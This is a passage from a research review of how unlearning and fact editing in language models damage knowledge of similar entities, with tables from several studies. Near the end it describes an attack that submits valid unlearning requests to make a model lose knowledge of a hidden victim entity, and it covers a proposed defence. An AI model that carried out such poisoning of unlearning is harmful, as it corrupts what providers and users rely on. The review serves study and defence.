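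With NPO and UNDIAL on Llama, damage was consistently greatest on test passages from the same topic cluster as the forget set. But unlearning some clusters did more damage to other topics, and some clusters were more vulnerable whatever the model unlearned, much as Bui and colleagues found with oboes and bell cotes in image generators.

### Predicting the damage

The damage varies between forget sets, so a developer might want to know in advance which ones would cause a lot of it. Su and colleagues trained statistical models to predict ρ from 80 features of the texts that can be measured before unlearning, such as their length, their variety of words and the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets.

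They tested the predictions on clusters that the statistical models had not seen. In cross-validation, which holds out each of nine clusters in turn, the best of three statistical models explained 53% to 87% of the variation in ρ, depending on the language model and unlearning method. On the tenth cluster, which the team had set aside entirely, the range was 58% to 89%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best of the three was picked after seeing the results.

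Distance between the two sets was the strongest single feature, with less damage at greater distances, but it was not enough by itself for every method. On Llama, predictions from the average embeddings alone had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the actual damage from NPO, compared with 0.56 for predictions from all the features. For UNDIAL, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.59. Elsewhere, the same study reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both language models, so it is unclear how reliably the predictions rank the risks.

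Training the predictor also required measurements of the damage from 90 earlier forget sets. A developer would need similar measurements for the same model and method. The predictions are about groups of passages rather than named people.

The damage can also affect entities that the developer is later asked to erase. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) tracked a model through a series of requests and found that it had forgotten part of the later targets before the requests to erase them were handled. Unlearning those targets at full strength then removed too much. At comparable levels of forgetting, handling the requests one after another harmed the model's general performance more than handling each one independently.

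### Losses that standard benchmarks missed

A general test can miss damage to a model's knowledge of a few topics. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards.

A separate language model wrote the test questions using keywords from the forget set. If a text to forget explained how to mix chemicals into a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model removed questions that were invalid or could be answered from the forget set. A judge model then scored the answers from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning an incomplete or meaningless answer.

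The team used three of the four unlearning methods to remove 50 harmful examples about topics such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. NPOGD combines NPO with training on retained text. The team tested the fourth method, RMU (the representation misdirection method described earlier), on a different model that had unlearned hazardous biology.

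The table gives scores before and after unlearning. MT-Bench also uses a judge to score open-ended answers, while MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Keyword questions | Keyword answers scoring 1 after unlearning (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
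| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

MMLU scores hardly changed, perhaps partly because the test is multiple choice, and a model can pick the right option even if it can no longer write a coherent answer. MT-Bench is the fairer comparison. Its scores did fall, but scores on the keyword questions fell about 2 to 11 times as far. The original models did slightly better on the keyword questions than on MT-Bench, so weaker initial knowledge does not explain the larger loss.

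For LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, the team stopped training when a classifier no longer found any harmful responses to the forget set. All three models therefore met the same standard for forgetting, although one could have gone further past it than another. For RMU, the team used a model that its developers had already released, so the RMU results are not directly comparable.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that exposed more failures. This model received a higher reward for worse answers from the unlearned model, and an extra reward for variety. The team kept only valid questions that had produced meaningless answers, then removed many near-duplicates. On the final lists, between 82.3% and 98.7% of the answers scored 1.

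The search selected questions because the unlearned models failed them, so these percentages do not measure how often the models fail ordinary questions. The 98.7% for RMU means 74 of 75 of these selected questions. The search shows that the failures exist and that the original models could answer most of the questions. It is weaker evidence that the failures are far from the target, because it started partly from the keyword questions, and the questions it found for RMU were close in meaning to those.

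The damage was hard to repair. After LLMU, Ko and colleagues trained the model to match the original model's answers to the questions it had failed. The keyword score recovered to 7.2, but 90% of the responses to the forget set were harmful again. Ordinary training on those questions raised the score to 7.5, with only 10% harmful responses. A new search then found more questions, and 65.5% of the answers to them scored 1.

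They also tried adding failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the original model. This kept harmful responses at zero, but the search found new failures every time, and the keyword score was 6.1 after one round, 2.4 after the next and 4.7 after a third. Each round's retain set included 100 of the keyword questions, so even direct protection did not work consistently.

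### Unlearning Joe Biden

Models that accept images as well as text can forget how to name a face. In *SGPVT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures. They used a handful of pictures of Joe Biden to make the model unlearn him, then asked it to identify Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Nancy Pelosi, Picasso, Mario, the Hulk and Hello Kitty. They plotted its accuracy on each subject against the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of that subject's pictures and Biden's.

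With both gradient ascent and NPO, accuracy was lower for subjects more similar to Biden. Li and colleagues describe the pattern as a smooth gradient, but it rests on only seven subjects. Three are politicians whom GPT-4 had listed as connected to Biden, and the others include cartoon and comic-book characters. The lower accuracy could therefore be due to looking like Biden, being a politician, or simply being a real person in a photograph. Adding photographs of people who look like Biden but have no connection to him would help distinguish these explanations.

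The team had kept only neighbours that the original model recognised in at least half of their pictures, and its average accuracy on the three politicians was 98.5%. The main results do not give this figure for the other four subjects, so part of the pattern could reflect how well the original model recognised each subject.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that two sizes of LLaVA identified correctly. The neighbours are Trump, Putin and Pelosi. SGPVT is the team's own method.

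| Method | 7B: Biden | 7B: neighbours | 13B: Biden | 13B: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0 | 98.5 | 94.0 | 99.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 8.0 | 68.5 | 8.0 | 46.1 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 54.6 | 10.0 | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 10.0 | 73.0 | 10.0 | 50.2 |
| SGPVT | 6.0 | 75.5 | 8.0 | 56.1 |

SGPVT makes artificial neighbours from the target's own pictures, so the developer does not need a list of real ones. It finds the parts of a picture's embedding that matter most for the target's name and rotates them by a chosen angle, which sets their cosine similarity to the originals. It then trains the model to respond to these altered embeddings as the original model would, while gradient ascent removes the target.

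Some methods that erased Biden equally well differed in how much they damaged the neighbours. In the 7B model, SGPVT and NPO both left Biden recognisable in 6.0% of pictures, but SGPVT preserved 20.9 points more accuracy on the neighbours. In the 13B model, SGPVT and gradient ascent both left him recognisable in 8.0% of pictures, and SGPVT preserved 10 points more. Even with SGPVT, accuracy on the neighbours fell by 23 points in the 7B model and 43 points in the 13B model.

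Unlearning sometimes caused less collateral damage in the larger model. When the team used gradient ascent to unlearn Trump, accuracy on his six neighbours fell from 93.1% to 18.8% in the 7B model but only from 91.9% to 86.0% in the 13B model. The two models forgot Trump to about the same extent, recognising him in 11.1% and 12.4% of pictures respectively. Similarity between the people cannot explain this difference, since both models had the same target and neighbours.

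After gradient ascent on Taylor Swift, the 13B model's accuracy on her neighbours fell by only 4.1 points, but the model had limited knowledge of them to lose. Before unlearning, it recognised them in just 45.7% of pictures.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. After unlearning Biden with gradient ascent, one model described Pelosi as a female politician without naming her, while the model that unlearned him with NPO called her Hillary Clinton. A model that unlearned Taylor Swift with gradient ascent identified Selena Gomez as Jennifer Lopez. All of these count as failures when accuracy is measured, but naming the wrong person can do more harm than giving no name.

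The length of training also had a large effect. In a test of SGPVT whose starting figures match those for Biden, the model still recognised the target in 86% of pictures and its neighbours in 98.5% after 5 steps. After 15 steps, it recognised the target in 12% and the neighbours in 72.1%. By step 20, it no longer recognised the target at all. By step 30, its accuracy on the neighbours was 0.5%, and its accuracy on a general benchmark had fallen from 57.8% to 47.9%.

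## Does editing a fact about one subject change what a language model says about similar subjects?

Editing a fact about one subject can change a language model's answers about others, and the change tends to be larger for subjects that the model represents similarly. After a single edit with a good method, the model still answers most simple questions about similar subjects correctly. The damage is greater in stricter tests, after thousands of edits, and when a developer uses editing to erase a person from the model entirely. There is much less evidence on whether it affects people of the same ethnicity or gender as the edited person.

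### How ROME changes one fact

Unlearning by training changes a model's weights in many small steps, whereas locate-and-edit methods calculate the change directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known of these methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" investigated where GPT-2 XL stores facts. It added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name in 1,000 prompts, which lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. It then restored hidden states one at a time. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward layers.

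ROME therefore edits one of these layers, where a weight matrix W turns the subject's key k into a value v, as described earlier. The method has three steps:

1. It computes the subject's key k\* by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer but hardly changes how it continues "[subject] is a".
3. It replaces W with a matrix that turns k\* into v\*:

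W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. The edited matrix changes the values of the sampled keys least in total, out of all the matrices that turn k\* into v\*. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

### Why similar subjects receive part of the edit

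The total disturbance may be small, but a subject with a similar key can still receive much of the edit. Hu and colleagues show that the value of another subject with key k changes by

p (v\* − Wk\*), where p = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

If p is 1, the other subject receives the whole edit, and if p is 0, it receives none.

In an invented example, each key has two entries. The first is usually large for every subject, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the edited subject's key is (2, 1), then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1), and the denominator of p is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.

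| Person | Key | Cosine with the edited key | Share of the edit, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anna | (2, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Carl | (2, −1) | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Carl's key has a higher cosine with the edited key than Ben's does, but none of the edit carries over to Carl. Most of what Carl's key shares with the edited key is the entry that is large for everyone, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives that entry less weight. So the ordinary cosine between two keys can be a poor guide to the damage.

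Changing a value does not always change the model's answer. Suppose the model scores "French" 3 points above "English" as the native language of all four people, and the full edit moves this gap 5 points towards English. If the later layers pass the change on in proportion, Anna's gap moves by 3.75 points, so the model now calls her a native English speaker. Ben's gap moves by 2.5 points, which leaves French ahead by half a point, so the model still calls him a native French speaker. Another similar edit could change his answer to English.

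Hu and colleagues show that such changes add up over a series of edits. When they edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also reports that performance on neighbouring facts declines continuously as ROME or MEMIT edits accumulate.

Other facts about the edited subject are usually the most at risk. ROME's key represents the subject, not the question, so these facts have nearly the same key and receive nearly the whole edit. Only the choice of v\* protects them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong, and most of these test facts concerned the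 edited subject. The damage was greater for facts with keys closer to the edited fact's key.

### Similar people or similar names?

Hu and colleagues also measured p between 128 facts in 11 language models. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Within a model family, larger models generally had values more concentrated around zero, which suggests less interference between facts.

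In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs had a p of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. One of the seven pairs was Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues infer that an edit in this layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. They attribute the overlap to closely related knowledge, since both men are native Russian speakers.

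Spelling may be a simpler explanation. The team took each key from the last word fragment of the subject's name, and many of the top pairs, such as Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud or Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, have similar endings. In GPT-2 Large, even the Honda S2000 and Windows 2000 had a p of 0.41. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer has no information about earlier words. Two names that end in the same fragment would therefore have identical keys in that layer.

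ROME edits the middle layers, which have access to more context, so overlap there may depend more on meaning. But a test that chooses neighbours by biography or appearance would miss people with similar names.

### What CounterFact missed

Meng and colleagues also created CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing editing methods. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Researchers then prompt the edited model about other people whose mother tongue is French, such as Montesquieu. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the model assigns a higher probability to the original answer than to the new one.

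Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made the test stricter in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* by putting the edited statement before each question. In this version, CounterFact+, the prompt begins with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the model then has to complete the sentence about Montesquieu. The table gives neighbourhood scores in percent, with each edit tested separately.

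| Method | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact+ | GPT-J: CounterFact | GPT-J: CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

On GPT-J, the model edited with ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model in the original test and 30 points below it in the stricter one. For MEMIT, the differences were 1 and 23 points. The extra sentence alone lowered the unedited model's score by 20 points, possibly because models are more likely to repeat words that have just appeared in the prompt, so an edited model's score is best compared with the unedited model's score on the same test.

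The neighbourhood score is based on only two possible answers, so the team also measured how much editing changed the probabilities of all possible next words. With ROME on GPT-J, this change was about 5 times as large in the stricter test as in the original test. With MEMIT, it was 11 times as large.

However, these errors may not come from similar keys. The extra sentence names the edited subject, so the model retrieves the new value, and attention can carry it into the next answer. The model might answer correctly about Montesquieu until someone mentions Darrieux. This can also happen with dissimilar subjects. In one of the team's examples, after an edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, mentioning the Louvre led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome. Neither test compares neighbours with less similar subjects, so the scores do not show whether edits do more damage to answers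 about neighbours.

### Newer editors and models

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared subjects across a wide range of similarity. They measured the cosine similarity between a model's hidden states for two facts, then edited one fact and recorded how much the log-probability of the original answer for the other changed. They used 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B) and five editing methods.

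Closeness inside the model predicts which answers an edit will change. The rank correlation between similarity and change was 0.70 to 0.85. Similarity between the facts' gradients was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.60.

The correlations may be higher than they would be for random pairs, because the team chose pairs to cover a wide range of effects. The study reports inconsistent results for a second measure, the overall shift in the model's output scores. One table gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88, while another gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what appear to be the same Llama 3 pairs. Both measures record the size of a change but not its direction, so some of the large changes may have made the right answer more likely.

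Many of the most similar facts were about different subjects. The team linked any two facts with a similarity above 0.7 and looked for clusters. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined different subjects. A fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship had 1,257 links. Damage is likely where facts are linked, but the team did not edit each fact to confirm this.

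Newer editing methods try to protect other facts directly. AlphaEdit (2025) allows only weight changes that leave the values of a large sample of keys unchanged. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that this protection is approximate because the sample is finite, and that the resulting unintended changes accumulate over successive edits.

Several studies from 2026 report severe damage after long series of edits:

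- In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 successive edits. Inserting 10,000 facts in a single batch still worked, so the number of edits alone does not explain the failure.
- *KLOD* (2026) measured locality, the extent to which answers outside the edit stay the same. After 3,000 edits, the best editor's score on CounterFact was only 44.75 out of 100 on Llama 3 8B and 29.45 on Qwen2.5 7B.
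- *ALOE* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit's locality fell to between 0.33 and 0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B, where a perfect score is 1. This test is strict, as it requires the model to generate exactly the same text as before.
- *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested edits about events. AlphaEdit's locality on Llama 3.1 8B was 40.6% after single edits and 20.0% after successive ones.

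The tests differ, so their scores are not comparable. They show that damage remains a problem for newer editing methods and models, but the scores are averages that do not separate similar subjects from dissimilar ones. The models are also small by current standards. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) notes that editing studies typically avoid the latest models, whose training data may include the test questions.

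### Effects by ethnicity, region and gender

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct demographic test, an early one, in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. They built Seesaw-CF, a set of 3,516 edits to people's field of work, native language, citizenship, gender or place of birth. They compared three editors on GPT-J: constrained fine-tuning, MEMIT, and MEND, which uses a second network to turn a gradient into a weight change. They also tested MEMIT on two versions each of Llama 2 and Mistral.

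One edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The test measures how much more likely the model is to give English than Dutch as the native language of actual native English speakers, such as Barack Obama. For each edit, the test includes up to 100 men and 100 women who already had the new attribute, grouped by race, geographic origin and gender.

The table gives the average change in this preference on GPT-J. A negative number means the model's preference for the right answer weakened.

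| Group tested | Citizenship, MEND | Citizenship, MEMIT | Birthplace, MEND | Birthplace, MEMIT | Language, fine-tuning | Language, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.10 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| East Asian | −0.22 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Jewish | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Latine | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| White | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

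Halevy and colleagues conclude that edited models become less confident especially about Asian and African subjects. The citizenship edits with MEND support this, since confidence fell by 0.28 for people of East Asian origin and 0.20 for people of African origin, compared with 0.02 for North Americans and 0.03 for Western Europeans. But when MEND edited birthplaces, confidence fell most for Jewish and white people and hardly at all for East Asians. The change in confidence differed between men and women by at most 0.013 for any editor or property.

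The effects were much smaller on the newer models. With MEMIT on Llama 2 and Mistral, no statistically significant drop in confidence for a racial group exceeded 0.014. The study reports that the instruction-tuned Mistral model's confidence fell for 33% of the combinations of racial group and property, but this figure includes even tiny drops.

Damage can also look like improvement in this test, because everyone tested after an edit already has the edited subject's new attribute. If editing one person's gender to female made the model call everyone female, the test would show only that the model's confidence rose for women, because it includes no men for that edit. After MEND edited gender, confidence rose by 0.89 to 0.98 for every racial group with results, which may reflect this kind of spillover. CounterFact would detect it, because its neighbours have the subject's old attribute.

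The results for gender edits with MEMIT on GPT-J are also inconsistent. One table gives a change of 0.05 for people of East Asian origin and another gives −0.05, and the signs differ between the two tables for every other region. The study's conclusion that gender edits reduced confidence in the gender of Asian, Black and Middle Eastern people is therefore uncertain.

### Harm to peers or a general rise in bias?

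Seesaw-CF does not test whether an edit harms the edited person's demographic peers. The test subjects share the edited person's new attribute but not necessarily their ethnicity or region. Most of the edits were to facts about white men, so the losses for East Asian people are not evidence of harm to peers. Researchers could measure that harm by editing facts about people from each group separately and comparing the effects on the same group and on others. No one appears to have replicated Seesaw-CF on newer models.

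The study's other tests mainly concern the edited people. After MEMIT changed a person's gender in GPT-J, the model's accuracy on that person's field of work fell from 24% to 7%. Such losses can occur without any link between gender and occupation, because all facts about a person have nearly the same key.

Three people also compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. For each flaw, such as sexism, they scored a pair 1 if the flaw was more common after the edit, −1 if it was more common before, and 0 if there was no difference. Sexism averaged 0.51 for gender edits, most of which changed the subject from male to female. In one case, the model described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as a female cat. For citizenship edits, mostly from a European country to an Asian, Middle Eastern or African one, xenophobia averaged 0.17 and racism 0.06.

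These descriptions may reveal bias that the model already had. If GPT-J already writes in a more sexist way about women, it will do so about anyone it now treats as a woman. Comparing its descriptions of women who were not the subject of an edit, before and after the edit, would show whether the bias had grown.

There is some evidence that editing can increase bias generally. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) used ROME to insert one biased sentence about gender into Llama 3 8B. Bias scores then rose for gender and for most other categories, including race, religion and sexual orientation, so the increase was not specific to groups similar to the one in the edit. The inserted sentence was deliberately biased, and the result may not apply to ordinary factual edits.

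### Erasing a person by editing

Developers can also use editing to make a model answer "unknown" to every question about someone. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, found that separate edits for each fact can conflict and leave some facts intact. Their method, CAE, coordinates the edits:

1. It collects facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, turns them into prompts and paraphrases them.
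2. It keeps the prompts with keys that best cover the main directions among all the keys. About 70 prompts per person are enough.
3. For each prompt, it finds a small change to a hidden state that makes the model answer "unknown". A penalty keeps the altered hidden states close to one another, so that the edits work together.
4. It combines these changes into one update and spreads it over several layers.

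The update to W is

Δ = R K_fᵀ (K_r K_rᵀ + K_f K_fᵀ)⁻¹

where R contains the desired changes, K_f the keys for the person to be erased, and K_r keys from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts. Another person with key k receives the change Δk, so people with keys similar to those in K_f are still at risk.

The team erased 100 entities one at a time from Llama 3 8B, using the RWKU benchmark. The neighbour questions test knowledge of facts closely related to the erased entity, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. NPO is the training method from the previous section.

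| Method | Target | Neighbours | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 52.1 |

CAE lowered the neighbour score by 18.5 points but the general knowledge score by only 1.4. On Llama 3.1 8B, the drops were 15.0 and 0.1 points. This is fairly strong evidence that the damage is concentrated near the target. But some neighbour questions may mention the target, which would make part of the loss hard to avoid.

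MEMIT and AlphaEdit both scored higher on neighbours than CAE, although Han and colleagues say that CAE preserves neighbours better than earlier methods. CAE does erase more than NPO for a similar amount of damage, scoring 10 points lower on the target and about the same on neighbours. MEMIT and NPO erased the target about equally well, but MEMIT did less damage to neighbours and general knowledge.

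The damage also depends heavily on who is erased. In a separate comparison on 10 of the entities, CAE lowered the average neighbour score on Llama 3 from 87.6 to 53.5, a drop almost twice as large as the one across all 100.

A smaller experiment erased five people from the model one after another and tested it on all five after each step. The results label some of them only by first name, and "Warren" is probably the investor Warren Buffett. Each row gives the scores after the named person was erased in addition to the earlier ones.

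| Last person erased | Stephen | Bruce Lee | Jackie Chan | Warren | Christina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Stephen | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Bruce Lee | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Jackie Chan | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Warren | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Christina | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Han and colleagues' results support their claim that earlier erasures last, but they also show collateral damage to people not yet erased. Erasing Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan, another martial arts actor, by 22 points. It lowered Warren's by 7 and left Christina's unchanged. Erasing Jackie Chan then lowered Warren's score by 50 points, although the two men have little obvious in common, and Christina's by only 4.

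Accumulated damage from three erasures might explain part of Warren's loss, but Christina's score hardly changed over the same steps. Erasing Jackie Chan alone from the original model would show how much of the loss comes from that one edit.

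## Can someone cause this damage on purpose?

Researchers have caused this damage on purpose in laboratory tests. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* reports that language models lost knowledge of chosen entities when researchers had them unlearn other entities. The tests used local copies of open models, and no deployed service is known to offer the kind of unlearning the attack needs.

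### Valid requests with a hidden victim

Most earlier attacks relied on requests that a careful provider could reject. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) describes a user who mixes extra material into the samples to be deleted, so that the model forgets more than it should. In *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), the attacker asks for the removal of data that was never in the training set, which works only if the provider doesn't check. In *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* (2024), Qian, Chen and colleagues designed an attack that uses genuine student records, choosing which to delete so that a classifier treats groups of students less equally but stays about as accurate overall.

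*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* applies a similar idea to language models. The attacker wants a model to lose its knowledge of one entity, the victim, but cannot ask for that directly. Instead, the attacker asks the provider to unlearn other entities whose representations overlap with the victim's because of superposition. The provider is willing to remove these entities, checks that the model has forgotten them and reports success, but nobody checks whether the model still knows about the victim.

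*From Anchors to Supervision* proposes making unlearning safer by letting people submit only a name and having the provider work out what the model should forget. That would prevent doctored samples, but not this attack, which needs only names.

There is little other evidence on language models. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (April 2026) stated that no earlier work had studied malicious unlearning requests against them.

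### The measured harm

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent and NPO. The victims came from three domains: general facts, medical terms, and terms for demographic groups taken from social media posts. The requested entities and a control group of unrelated entities came from a pool of 100,000 Wikidata entries. For each entity, the models had to say what it was, what category it belonged to and what it was associated with. Another language model graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

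The table gives the average drop in score after unlearning, calculated from the study's results for the two methods.

| Domain | Llama: victims | Llama: requested | Llama: unrelated | Qwen: victims | Qwen: requested | Qwen: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Medical terms | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Demographic groups | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

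Across all 12 combinations of model, domain and method, victims' scores fell by an average of 0.331, and those of unrelated entities by 0.082. The victims' largest drop, from 0.850 to 0.281, was for demographic groups on Llama with gradient ascent.

In 8 of the 12 combinations, the victims lost more than the entities in the request. This can happen because each victim overlaps with several requested entities and the damage can add up, as it does when a developer projects out several related directions. For demographic groups on Llama, the victims' average loss rose from 0.117 with one requested entity per victim to 0.417 with sixteen. On Qwen, the loss had stopped growing by eight requested entities per victim.

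The damaged models often still answered fluently. One described Australia as a science fiction film and "Italian" as a programming language, and another answer described "women" as the title of a psychological thriller. When asked to describe Nintendo as a medical technology company, the original model refused, but the altered one invented a justification. These are selected examples from single runs, so they don't show how common each kind of error is.

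An attacker who could not see inside the model did less damage in most cases. On Qwen, the victims lost 0.090 to 0.288, compared with 0.145 to 0.358 when the attacker had full access.

Two features of the experiment may make the threat look larger than it would be in practice. The averages cover only victims for which the researchers found enough overlapping entities to use in unlearning requests, so they do not apply to entities in general. The researchers also mention training on retained examples only as part of their defence, so they probably ran the unlearning itself without any. Choi and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO ruined a model when used without retained examples and did far less harm with them.

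### What the random requests establish

To check whether unlearning any large set of entities would harm the victims, the researchers also submitted random requests of the same size from the same pool. These lowered the victims' score by only 0.052 on average and the score of unrelated entities by 0.027, so the number of requested entities cannot explain the harm. The result also suggests that an ordinary request would seldom do this much damage to a given victim by accident, although real requests are not random.

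The control does not match the amount of forgetting, and the study does not report how much the models forgot about the randomly requested entities. If they forgot less about these entities, the collateral damage would probably have been smaller too, whether or not representations overlapped.

The scores for unrelated entities partly show how serious this problem is. On Llama, the chosen requests lowered these scores by an average of 0.097 and the random requests by only 0.005, so the random requests seem to have disturbed the model much less overall. Part of the difference in harm to victims could therefore come from stronger unlearning. On Qwen, the chosen and random requests did similar damage to unrelated entities (0.068 and 0.050), but victims lost 0.242 with the chosen requests and 0.062 with the random ones. Overall disturbance is less likely to explain that difference, so the Qwen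 results are better evidence that the choice of entities matters, even though the harm to victims was smaller than on Llama.

Comparing victims with unrelated entities in the same altered model avoids the problem. Random requests harmed the victims only slightly more than unrelated entities, so there is little sign that the victims were more fragile to begin with, the way oboes and bell cotes were in image generators. A stricter test would stop each run once the model had forgotten the requested entities to the same degree, as Wybitul and colleagues did when they compared models.

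### Do the victims resemble the requested entities?

The study compared the labels in 10,078 linked pairs, each made up of a victim and an entity whose representation overlaps with the victim's. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap in wording averaged only 0.072, and 0.016 for demographic groups. Similarity in meaning, measured with a small text-embedding model, averaged 0.657, which the researchers call moderate. They conclude that a provider who looked only for requests close in meaning to a protected entity would miss many of the links.

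The study reports no similarity for random pairs, so it is hard to tell how unrelated its pairs are. It also reports that all its values lie between 0 and 1, although cosines can be negative. If the researchers rescaled the cosines to fit that range, 0.657 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.31. If they did not, many of the pairs may be fairly close in meaning.

The internal overlap also depends on how one measures it. For 30 pairs involving demographic groups on Llama, the similarity was 0.9996 when the model processed the bare names, but 0.263 on average when it processed three questions about them. With the same questions, the average similarity between victims and unrelated entities was 0.130. These figures cover only the layers in which the researchers had already detected overlap, which raises them. The bare names might look nearly identical partly because of how the model handles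 short inputs, rather than because of what it knows about the entities.

This finding bears on the hypothesis that look-alikes suffer most, because it means that severe damage in a language model does not require obvious resemblance. Resemblance may still add some risk of its own. The researchers could not test this because they chose pairs by internal overlap and did not compare them with pairs that are close in meaning but overlap little. The finding fits the editing results of Hu and colleagues, who also found overlap between facts with no obvious connection. It is weak evidence about face recognition, where the model computes the representation from the face itself, so look-alikes are more likely to be close inside the model too.

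### Checking before and repairing afterwards

The study's defence, Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP), leaves the unlearning method unchanged and adds one stage before it and one after. Before unlearning, the provider compares the requested entities with a list of entities it wants to protect and flags those with overlapping representations. The provider still carries out the request and does not need to guess whether it is malicious.

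After unlearning, the provider trains the model to answer questions about the flagged entities correctly again. Like training on a retain set, this can also bring back the requested entities. SAUP therefore continues gradient ascent on them, pushes their representations away from those of the flagged entities, and trains on unrelated entities to keep them stable. It also alters the repair step itself. If g is the gradient for restoring the flagged entities and r the gradient for restoring the requested ones, SAUP replaces g with

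g − max(0, g · r / ‖r‖²) r

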